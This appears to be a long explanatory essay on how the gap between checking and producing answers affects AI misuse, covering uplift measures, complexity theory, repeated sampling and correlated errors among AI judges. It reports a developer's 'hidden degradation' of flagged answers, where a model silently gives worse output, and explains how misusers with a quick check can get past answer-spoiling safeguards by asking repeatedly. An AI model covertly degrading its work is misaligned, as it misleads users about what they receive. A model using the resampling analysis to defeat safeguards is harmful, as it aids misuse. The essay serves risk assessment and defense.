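# How the gap between checking and producing answers shapes AI misuse and the defenses against it

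## What checking an answer means, and what counts as uplift

The verification-generation asymmetry is the difference in difficulty between checking an answer and producing it. It matters for AI misuse because chatbots and similar AI models answer nearly every question within seconds, and some of those answers are wrong. A misuser, meaning a person who wants a model's help to cause harm, benefits from the right answers and loses time, money or worse on the wrong ones. How easily that person can tell them apart affects both how dangerous the model is in their hands and how well a developer's defenses work. A defense that spoils answers, for example, barely slows down somebody who spots the fault at once and asks again.

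Some answers take much longer to check than others, as two harmless examples show. A cyclist forgets the code to her own four-dial padlock, and a model suggests one. She tries it and knows within a second whether it is right. Another user asks how to prune an old apple tree and gets a page of confident advice. He follows it in winter but can't judge the results until the next harvest, most of a year later.

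Producing an answer means arriving at it, whether by work, by luck or by asking someone. A check is any test that shows the user whether the answer is right. A cyclist who tries one code a second on a padlock with 10,000 possible codes may need close to three hours to find the right one unaided, but only one second to check it. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this pattern asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, and computer scientists study a version of it in the class NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Advice on pruning an apple tree is quicker to produce than to check, since a model can write it in under a minute but testing it takes at least a season.

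"Producing" an answer can mean producing any answer or producing a right one, though. The cyclist could name four digits instantly, but she needs an afternoon to find the right four. Likewise, sound pruning advice takes years of experience, while plausible advice takes none. AI models have made plausible answers nearly effortless to produce in almost every field, and right answers a good deal easier to produce in many. They have done less to make checking easier. For example, they can't make an apple tree fruit sooner, so testing pruning advice on a tree still takes as long as it did before. As producing answers takes less work, checking them becomes a larger share of the total.

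### Who can test an answer, and when

Anyone can check certain answers in seconds, without training. Examples are the padlock code and the title of a half-remembered film, which most people recognize as soon as they hear it. A wrong answer sets them back so little that they can try another right away.

Other answers need skill or equipment to test. Someone who reads no Japanese cannot tell whether a model's Japanese translation of a letter is polite or insulting, while a bilingual friend can tell in a minute. The person with the question must borrow, buy or learn what the test requires. Sometimes they lack information instead. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, describes problems that can be checked only with "privileged information", such as competition mathematics, where the checker needs the official answers.

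People can test other answers only by carrying out the whole plan. The pruning advice is one example, and a plan for a new café is another. These answers are hard to check partly because the results take time and partly because people learn little from a failure. If the café stays empty, its owner knows that something was wrong, but not whether it was the street, the prices or the coffee.

The boundaries are blurry because most long plans contain parts that a person can test early. Kim makes the same point about problems in general, which often contain subproblems that can be checked separately. The café owner can confirm the rent by phone and taste the coffee, but she has no such quick test for whether customers will come. Even if every step passes its own test, the plan can still fail when the steps are combined. A long plan is therefore about as hard to check as the part that can't be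 tested easily.

### What a check costs

How hard an answer is to check depends on the time, money and skill the check takes, and on how much it exposes the checker to danger or detection. Money can partly make up for a lack of time. A gardener with one tree can test one piece of pruning advice a year, whereas an orchard owner who pays for more trees and labor can test forty in one winter and have the results by autumn.

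Noise in the result makes everything else about checking more demanding. A late frost can ruin the harvest after perfect pruning, and a fine summer can make up for bad pruning, so one harvest from one tree is weak evidence either way. The gardener needs several years, several trees, or some unpruned trees for comparison. Testing a code on the padlock involves almost no noise, because unless the lock has rusted, it opens for the right code and no other.

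Exposure is easy to forget because so many everyday checks carry none. Testing a code takes the cyclist a second, but if the same four digits were for a bank card, she could try only two or three times, because cash machines commonly block a card after a few wrong codes. The bank would also have a record of her attempts. Exposure can also mean physical danger. A homeowner could find out whether a wire is live by touching it, while an electrician finds out safely with a cheap tester. Both kinds of exposure are a bigger problem for a misuser than for an honest user, since a misuser has to test out of sight and cannot easily ask an expert without explaining what the answer is for.

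How hard an answer is to check depends on who is checking it. An experienced orchardist reads the neighbor's page of advice and sees, before anyone cuts, that one of the cuts would remove the wood that bears next year's apples. She still cannot foresee the harvest exactly, but she can reject most of the bad advice in a minute. For her, checking the page is much closer to trying a padlock code than it is for him. Calling an answer "hard to check" is therefore incomplete without specifying for whom, and the same is true of any claim about which harmful uses a model helps with.

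### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other resources open to them, such as the internet. If the neighbor's library has a good book on apple trees, a model that repeats the book gives him no uplift, however expert its advice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates expert advice from uplift in its criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One criterion is whether a model teaches as well as an experienced instructor with a doctorate. Another, the only one of the two that concerns uplift, is whether the model adds to what a person could do with publicly available tools.

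Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, put the comparison into a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

Here HAI is how well people perform with the model, and H is how well they perform with only ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If they could not do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a "novel-capability flag", which calls for the closest scrutiny. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has published an essay on laboratory trials with a similar question: could novices use AI to do tasks they otherwise could not?

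The ratio is convenient because it has no units, so researchers can compare gains in typing speed with gains in exam scores. But it doesn't show the absolute size of a gain. If one person's success rate rises from 1% to 5%, the ratio is 5, while a rise from 50% to 100% gives a ratio of only 2, even though the first gain is 4 percentage points and the second is 50. Readers therefore need the two numbers behind any uplift figure to interpret it.

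Readers of an uplift study also need to know whose performance it measured. Gupta and colleagues argue that a study has to specify the type of person, the tools in the baseline, the scope of the task and the scoring before anyone can interpret its result. They distinguish generative uplift, where the model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps improve the person's existing plan. The type of person can differ between fields even within one company's rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose threshold for CBRN weapons concerns someone who is not an expert in the subject, while its threshold for cyberattacks concerns a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly undergraduate knowledge. These two people differ as much in what they can check as in what they can produce unaided.

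The baseline can also move with time. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model needs stronger protection. In April 2025, it set the framework's biological and chemical threshold by comparison with the tools available in 2021, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Uplift measured against a fixed baseline includes everything AI has added since. A study that lets its comparison group use last year's chatbot measures only what the newest model adds, so it can report a small uplift while the total keeps growing. The 2021 baseline may not last, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

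*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists organizations that use "uplift" differently. RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI sometimes uses it for changes between versions of a model. The paper prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes that access to a model helps, when it may do nothing or make people worse at the task. The apple tree example shows why this objection is fair.

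### Why a model that is often wrong can still help

Suppose the cyclist's train leaves in five minutes. Alone, she can try 300 of the 10,000 codes in that time, which gives her a 3% chance of finding the right one. She tells the model about the birthdays and old house numbers in her family, and it lists twenty codes. Only one is right, but she can try all twenty in twenty seconds, so she catches her train.

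Suppose the model gives the neighbor twenty ways to prune his tree, and again only one is good. He cannot tell which, and with one tree and one winter he can try only one, so he has a 5% chance of choosing well. If the library book would have given him a 50% chance, trusting the model over the book leaves him worse off.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model on its own, to see whether the person contributes anything beyond passing on its output. They divide the joint result by the better of the two solo results, the person's or the model's, and call this the synergy ratio, *S*. The invented figures above give the following results for the two cases.

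| Task | Person with ordinary tools | Model alone, one answer | Person with model | *U* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock, five minutes | 3% | 5% | 100% | 33 | 20 |
| Apple tree, one winter | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model is equally unreliable in both rows. In the padlock row, the whole jump from 5% to 100% comes from the cyclist's ability to test each code by pulling on the lock. The right code still has to be on the list, because checking can only find a good answer if the model has given one.

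The large gains go to people who can recognize a right answer but could not have found it themselves, and these are not necessarily the best checkers. The orchardist would probably pick out the good method from the twenty ways to prune, but she already knew how to prune, so her uplift is close to nothing. According to METR's essay, trials of this sort measure a model's capability together with the participants' ability to use it, and skill at checking is part of that ability.

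### Other meanings of verification

"Verification" has several other meanings in writing about AI, so "check" is a better word for a user's test of an answer. Identity verification, for example, establishes who a user is, as when a company asks for a passport before opening an account, but doesn't test whether an answer is good. A developer may rely on it for trusted access, which means fewer restrictions for users who have proved their identity and purpose.

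In software, verification often means a test or proof that a machine can carry out. The programmer Alperen Keles describes this computational verification as stating facts about a program in a form that a computer can check, and adds that people still have to decide which facts matter. A formal proof, the strictest version, shows that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. The cyclist needs far less, since she only wants one lock to open once. People who want a program to fail once are in the same position, while those who want it never to fail need something closer to a proof.

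Governance specialists use the word in another way. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a talk from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, distinguishes asking whether a system one controls has the right properties from asking the same about a system someone else controls. The second question arises when one party has to convince another that its AI system has the properties it promised.

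### Four safeguards

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to limit misuse. Many safeguards rely on a classifier, a program that reads a conversation and labels it as risky or not. Four safeguards change what a misuser has to check, or how often.

- A refusal is an open statement by the model or system that it will not answer, as when Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the reasoning of its Fable models.
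- Fallback passes a flagged request to a weaker model and tells the user so, which is how Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's treatment of risky biology requests.
- Hidden degradation gives a flagged user a worse answer without saying so, a practice that Anthropic applied to some requests about building advanced language models and then, as the programmer Simon Willison reported, replaced with visible fallback after an outcry.
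- A rate limit caps how many requests a user may make in a given time, and so how many candidate answers that user can collect and test.

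## What complexity theory says about finding and checking

Whether any of these safeguards slows a misuser down depends on how much effort a check takes. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has a famous conjecture about finding and checking answers. The conjecture covers much less than the slogan "checking is easier than producing", though people who write about AI often rely on the theory when they assume that a check takes little effort.

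### Problems with a quick check

The conjecture concerns a class of problems called NP, whose definition is built around a checker. NP contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given Sudoku grid has a solution. A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate *w*, meaning a piece of evidence, that a fast procedure *V* accepts:

$$x \text{ has the answer yes} \iff V(x, w) = \text{accept, for some short } w$$

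Here *x* is the particular case, such as one printed grid. "Short" and "fast" mean that the length of *w* and the running time of *V* grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*, such as its square. If the right answer is no, *V* rejects every *w*. The definition does not include a way to find *w*.

In a four-by-four Sudoku, for example, each row, column and two-by-two corner box must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 once.

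```
1 . . 4
. . 1 .
2 . . .
. 3 . 1
```

The certificate is the completed grid, whose rows are 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321. *V* confirms that the six printed digits are unchanged, then checks the four rows, four columns and four boxes. A person can do this in under a minute. The ten empty cells can be filled in 4¹⁰ ways, a little over a million, and only one passes.

People solve a Sudoku by deduction rather than by trying a million fillings. The left column lacks a 3 and a 4, and the bottom row already has its 3, so the bottom left cell must be 4. The rest follows in the same way. Complexity theorists want to know whether some such shortcut keeps working on every grid as grids grow. A half-empty 16-by-16 grid has only 48 rows, columns and boxes to check, but about 10¹⁵⁴ possible fillings.

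P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem from scratch. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is also true, so that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts it informally as whether brute-force search, trying the possibilities one by one, is sometimes essentially the best method.

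The question is still open, as *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) noted at the end of November. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though their reasons fall short of proof. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons. The first is that many people have looked for quick methods and failed, though this is not mathematical evidence. The second is that a quick method for any of the hardest problems in NP would give a quick method for all of them, which seems too good to be true.

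Recent AI results have moved expert opinion only slightly. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns calculations built from additions and multiplications. The next day, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% in October after another AI result, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

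### "Some input breaks it" and "no input breaks it"

A certificate proves that something exists, such as a solution, a route or a flaw. Many claims people want to check have a different logical form.

A calendar program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is slightly wrong, because 1900 was not a leap year and 2100 will not be one. A tester who starts at March 1, 1900 and tries every date in order will see 73,049 correct results, covering two full centuries, before the program prints the nonexistent date February 29, 2100.

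"Some date breaks this program" is an existence claim, so a single failing date proves it, and anyone can check that date by running the program and looking at a calendar. "No date breaks this program" is a universal claim. One failing date refutes it, but each passing date rules out only one possible failure, and 73,049 passing dates did not make the claim true. A software exploit supports an existence claim, while the promise that a patch has made a program safe is a universal claim.

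AI agents searching for proofs face the same imbalance. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) describes a public project, Open Goat, in which an agent can earn credit by disproving another agent's idea. A single counterexample keeps everyone else from following a false lead, while many passed checks are harder to interpret.

Some universal claims are easy to check. If the calendar program accepts only dates in the next thousand years, a computer can try all of them in moments. A programmer who knows the rule about century years can see the mistake in one line of code without running the program. But the number of possible inputs doubles with every extra bit, so a program that reads 100 bits has about 10³⁰ of them. That is too many to try, so someone has to find a proof that covers them all, and computer scientists don't know whether every true claim of this kind has a short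 proof.

When there is no limit on how long a program may run, no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose such a procedure *H* existed. A programmer could then write a program *D* that reads the text of any program, uses *H* to predict whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "loops". When *D* is run on its own text, whatever *H* predicts is wrong, so *H* cannot exist. Computer scientists call problems like this undecidable.

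The same limit applies to the claim that no input breaks a program. A program can run another program to the end and then crash. It reaches that crash if and only if the other program halts, so a method that could always tell whether a program is free of crashes could also tell whether the other program halts, which is impossible in general. The answer is still easy for a great many individual programs. For example, a program with no loops and no calls to itself always halts.

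### Is checking easier in general?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the halting problem to argue that checking an answer is not, in general, easier than producing one. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ applies only to problems selected for that property. Even within NP, it implies only that some problems are harder to solve than to check, since problems in P are quick to solve and quick to check.

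His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. One line of code is enough, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so checking an answer to this task can be harder than producing one.

Several readers of his argument replied that the example compares two different tasks. The producer can pick any program, including the easiest one, while the checker must handle any program it is given. If both have to answer the same yes-or-no question, checking need never be much harder than finding, because a checker who knows the producer's method can repeat it. This reasoning, which also shows that P is contained in NP, is correct, but it helps only a checker who has the method and can run it. A beginner with a page of pruning advice can't check it this way, because they lack the orchardist's method and her trained judgment.

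A more practical reply is that someone who delegates work doesn't have to judge every possible answer. A customer who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, if she orders a pile of sand at least six inches high and gets one so close to six inches that only a precise instrument could tell whether it is tall enough, she can ask for more sand. The producer can also supply evidence with the answer. A customer may be unable to tell whether a number of several hundred digits is the product of exactly two primes, but if the producer also supplies the primes, a computer can confirm it almost at once.

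Asking again for a clearer answer works well when one exists. The cyclist with the padlock never has to accept an unclear answer, and a customer can nearly always get a simpler program. The man with the apple tree can keep sending back the page of advice, and he may get better prose each time, but no version can show him what apples the tree will bear next autumn.

The strategy also weakens when an adversary chose the answer. An honest producer's unclear cases look unclear, but a dishonest producer can search for a case that seems clear and is wrong, such as a program that appears to run forever but stops after a week. The checker's method then has to work on every answer the adversary might pick, which turns the check into a universal claim. Defenders of easy checking replied that finding a hidden flaw in a program may be very hard, but once somebody points it out, others can usually confirm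 it quickly. Entries in contests for deceptive code, for example, are fairly easy to follow once explained.

That answer is good but incomplete. It shows that a second expert, or a second AI system, can help a great deal by pointing out flaws, but a person can repair one flaw after another without ever learning whether any remain. The checker must also be able to follow the explanation. Jurors hear two lawyers contradict each other, each with a chance to point out the other's mistakes, and many still can't tell who is right (though juries also err for other reasons).

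Wentworth is right on the narrow question, because no theorem shows that checking is always easier than producing. But his critics are right about a large share of ordinary work, where the customer chooses the task and sets the terms, and the producer isn't trying to fool anyone.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

Theorists have also tried to work out how much harder finding is than checking within NP, where checking is quick by definition. Their standard test case is 3-SAT. In one example, a host has *n* possible guests and a list of three-part conditions, such as "Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Cleo stays away". The problem is to decide whether any guest list satisfies at least one part of every condition. Checking a proposed list takes one pass through the conditions, but there are 2ⁿ possible lists, which is about a billion for 30 guests and a billion billion for 60.

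*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes what theorists had assumed about this problem. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under ETH, there is some constant *c* > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*). In the party example, adding some fixed number of guests, perhaps ten or a hundred, always doubles the work. The strong form, SETH, concerns conditions with *k* parts instead of three. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a *k* for which no method runs in time 2^((1−ε)*n*), so with long enough conditions, no method can do much better than trying every list.

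Both are false. In late October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its algorithm handles *n* variables and *m* conditions of any fixed length *k* in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent still grows with *n*, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. As the guest list gets longer, it takes more and more extra guests to double the work. This running time contradicts ETH, and therefore also SETH, because SETH implies ETH.

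Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), in the same week. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Like OpenAI's, the algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) pointed to a simpler, 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

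The result narrows the assumed gap between finding and checking for 3-SAT and its relatives but doesn't close it, since the new running time is still far above any fixed power of *n*. The result also doesn't extend to all of NP. Fortnow's examples of problems it doesn't reach are Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to a target, and the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for a short round trip. Their best algorithms still take roughly 2^(*n*/2) and 2ⁿ steps, because translating either problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. Theorists had also used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems are hard. Those conclusions have lost their support but may still be true.

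The refutation doesn't change how fast anyone can solve 3-SAT in practice. Even ignoring the hidden constants and using base-2 logarithms, the factor that multiplies *n* in the exponent is still 0.97 for a million variables and reaches one half only at about 10⁷⁷ variables. The actual algorithm needs far larger inputs than that to improve on exhaustive search. Szeider worked through the parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that even the better version only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large. Ordinary SAT programs solve many large cases quickly with a technique called conflict-driven clause learning, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat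 it.

### How much carries over to misuse

These programs succeed because a problem that is hard in theory can be easy in most practical cases. Complexity theorists usually classify a problem by its worst case, so it counts as hard if every method is slow on some inputs, even if those inputs are rare. Someone misusing AI has a particular case to solve, and it may be an easy one. Even a proof that P and NP differ would therefore not show whether a particular harmful task is infeasible.

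A problem can also be easy in theory but hard in practice. The cyclist's padlock has a fixed number of codes, so a complexity theorist would not call opening it hard, even if trying the codes makes her miss her train. Theorists study how the work grows as inputs grow without limit, and they ignore constant factors that can decide whether a person succeeds in an afternoon, in a year or never. For the same reason, a proof that P equals NP might not give anyone a usable shortcut. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that such a proof would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

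P versus NP also concerns methods that solve every case from scratch, whereas an AI model draws on what people have already written and may be right only some of the time. In 2022 Fortnow argued that machine learning was bringing many of the benefits of P = NP without the loss of cryptography. He thought then that an AI system able to fill in and check the proofs in his papers was a long way off, but he writes in Computational Complexity that models were finding the proofs themselves in less than five years. Finding answers has become much easier in practice while the theoretical question remains open, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP is not a reliable reason to expect dangerous answers to stay hard to find.

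The largest difference is in the checker. In the definition of NP, *V* is exact and fast, gives the same result every time and works equally well for everyone. A misuser whose answer is a piece of software may have a checker close to that, but one whose answer needs a physical test does not. Some answers have no certificate at all, meaning nothing short that a person could inspect today to learn whether the plan will work. Calling such a task "hard to check" in the language of NP would be misleading, because the definition of NP assumes the quick check that is missing.

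The definition is still useful because, for any harmful use, we can ask what the certificate would be and who could run the test. If there is a suitable certificate and the person misusing the model can test it, the model's errors offer little protection.

The difference between existence and universal claims carries over to AI misuse almost unchanged, because it is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on running times or input size. Someone who needs one thing to fail once can stop at the first success, while someone whose plan has thirty steps needs all thirty to work. Some harmful uses are like the first case and others are like the second, and defenders' tasks vary in the same way.

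The point about adversaries also applies to misuse, with the roles reversed. Most discussions of AI safety assume an honest user who worries that the model might deceive them. A misuser normally deals with a model whose mistakes are accidental, which are easier to handle because they are often easy to spot and a second request may fix them. But if a developer deliberately spoils answers to risky requests, the developer can choose errors that are hard to spot, and asking again may only bring another spoiled answer.

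## Repeated attempts with and without a reliable check

A user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can quickly get ten more, but the extra answers help only if the user can pick out a right one. Suppose the treasurer of a chess club wants a spreadsheet formula for each member's yearly fee, with discounts for juniors and for people who join after June, and each formula a model writes for her has a 20% chance of being right. Her predecessor left a sheet with the correct fee for every kind of member, so she can paste in each formula and immediately check its results against the sheet.

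### What another attempt is worth

Call the chance that one attempt is right *p*, and suppose that attempts are independent, so that a failure leaves the chances of the next attempt unchanged. All *k* attempts then fail with chance (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and a user with a perfect check succeeds within *k* attempts with chance

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.2, the treasurer has a 67% chance of success within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten. On average she needs 1/*p* attempts, which is five. If producing an answer costs *g* and checking it costs *c*, her average total cost is

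$$\frac{g+c}{p}$$

At a minute for each, she finishes in ten minutes on average. For the man with one apple tree, every check takes a year, so if his advice is also right one time in five, he waits five years on average. A faster chatbot would save him a few minutes, while one that is right twice as often would save him two and a half years. Safeguards that spoil answers lower *p*, and caps on requests limit *k*.

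Without the sheet, she couldn't tell which of ten formulas were right, just as the man couldn't tell which of the twenty ways to prune his tree were right. Whichever formula she picked would have a 20% chance of being right, the same as if she had asked once.

Many real checks are only partly reliable. Suppose she has no sheet but knows her own fee, and tests each formula against that. A right formula always passes, but so do 30% of the wrong ones, because their mistakes affect only juniors or people who join late. Out of 100 formulas, 20 are right and pass, and 24 of the 80 wrong ones pass too. The first formula that passes is right only 45% of the time (20 out of 44), however many she tries.

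Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a check passes a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the chance of ending up with a right answer after *N* attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = tp, \qquad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

Here *a* is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes, right or wrong. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as attempts add up. The overall chance therefore can't exceed *a*/*s*, however many attempts there are. The treasurer's chance is 20% after one attempt, 31% after two and 43% after five, and it never reaches 46%. To raise that limit to 90%, she would need a check that passes fewer than 3% of wrong formulas.

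Rejecting right answers does less damage, as long as the check also rejects all the wrong ones. A check that passes half of the right formulas and none of the wrong ones would only double her average number of attempts, from five to ten. The exception is a check that rejects everything, which is a common fault when AI models write the checks. In one batch of 222 checking programs, *VerifierBench* (2026) found that between 68 and 75, depending on the condition, rejected every answer, including the right ones. Someone who can't test a model's answer may therefore not get a working test by asking a model to write one.

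The table shows the chance of ending up with a right answer when the user makes up to ten attempts.

| Chance that one answer is right | No check | Check that passes 30% of wrong answers | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 45% | 89% |
| 95% | 95% | 98% | almost 100% |

In the last row, a user who can't check anything does nearly as well as one with a perfect check. The difficulty of checking protects against misuse only while models are often wrong, and it protects less as they improve.

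Checking becomes valuable again when a plan has many steps. If a plan has thirty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and all of them have to work, the plan works 21% of the time. A user who can test each step, and ask once more when one fails, raises each step's chance of being right to 99.75% and the plan's chance of working to 93%.

### Repeated sampling in practice

Researchers call repeated attempts at the same problem repeated sampling. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, measured its effect with and without a good check. In one experiment, an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, tried to fix real problems that users had reported in software projects, and each project had a suite of tests that showed whether a repair worked. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250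 attempts each, compared with 43% for the best system of the time in a single attempt. Retrying could also cost less than using a stronger model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

The same team also tried mathematical word problems, for which they had no automatic check that a user could run. When a small Llama model generated 100 answers per problem, at least one was right for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 answers this rose to 98.44%. The team then tried to pick the right answer without the answer key, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model score them. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers, the largest improvement with these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Taking the most common answer fails when the right answer appears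 only once in a thousand tries and a wrong one appears more often.

The software result is far below what the formula for independent attempts predicts. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, 250 attempts would solve practically all of them. The model solved only 56% because some problems were easy for it and others were nearly impossible. Iyengar shows the size of this effect with the Llama model's word problems. Llama solved the average problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% within ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Calculating from each problem's measured success rate gives 61%, because Llama almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

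A user normally has one question and doesn't know whether the model finds it easy or hopeless. Each failure is some evidence that it is hopeless, and if the check is imperfect, each failure also makes a later success less trustworthy. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this with a simple model of easy and hard tasks, using values from a small Llama model on programming exercises. In that model, 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% if the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to 42% if it comes on the third.

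Human graders have found the same pattern in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experts regraded solutions that an automatic check had accepted. They judged 28% of the solutions false on problems that had needed two attempts, 35% on those that had needed three or four, and 49% on those that had needed five to eight. Two AI judges were far too lenient on the same kind of sample. One flagged about half as many false solutions as the experts did, and the other about a quarter as many.

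Programs that pass the tests can still contain quite ordinary errors. In one exercise that Stroebl and colleagues describe, the program had to keep only the positive numbers in a list. The model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the tests but were wrong. For some models, this happened so often that even unlimited attempts could not match GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt. The study covers short programming exercises and models from 2024, so its percentages are dated, but the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve is mathematical and applies to any check that passes some wrong answers.

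More attempts can even be harmful when acting on a wrong answer has serious consequences. When Stroebl and colleagues counted each wrong program that passed as four times as bad as a right one was good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined this way. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. Similarly, the treasurer should use the first formula that passes only if a wrong one would do her less than five-sixths as much harm as a right one would do good. A misuser may lose months of work on a wrong answer, or get hurt or caught. So the people whose checks are dangerous or slow also stand to lose the most by acting on a doubtful pass.

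When a check gives a score, a user who keeps the top-scoring answer out of thousands is selecting for whatever produces extreme scores, which may not be correctness. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the result depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among the highest scores. If the scores of wrong answers vary widely enough, the top-scoring answer out of 10,000 can be more likely to be wrong than the top-scoring answer out of ten.

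### Asking a second model

A user without a check may ask a second model whether the first one's answer is right. If the treasurer's second model passes every right formula and 30% of wrong ones, it is as useful as testing her own fee, and a formula that passes has a 45% chance of being right. If a third model had the same error rate and made its mistakes independently, only 9% of wrong formulas would pass both, and a formula that passed both would have a 74% chance of being right. A fourth such model would raise that to 90%. But if every model passes the same wrong formulas, the chance stays at 45% however many she asks.

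Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the better model's errors are all shared. At a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written verdicts, the figure is 2.1%, four times the independent one.

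The researchers tested 15 open models, and up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Choosing the second model from a different family helped little. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the activity, that rate rose slightly. A user can catch some shared errors without knowing the answer by asking about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, but a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards will pass this test.

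Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings. The panel was more reliable when it was unanimous, and was then right 90.9% of the time.

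Iyengar found a similar overlap in mathematics, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges can make matters worse, because a wrong answer that most judges accept then nearly always passes. The problem doesn't seem to fade as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

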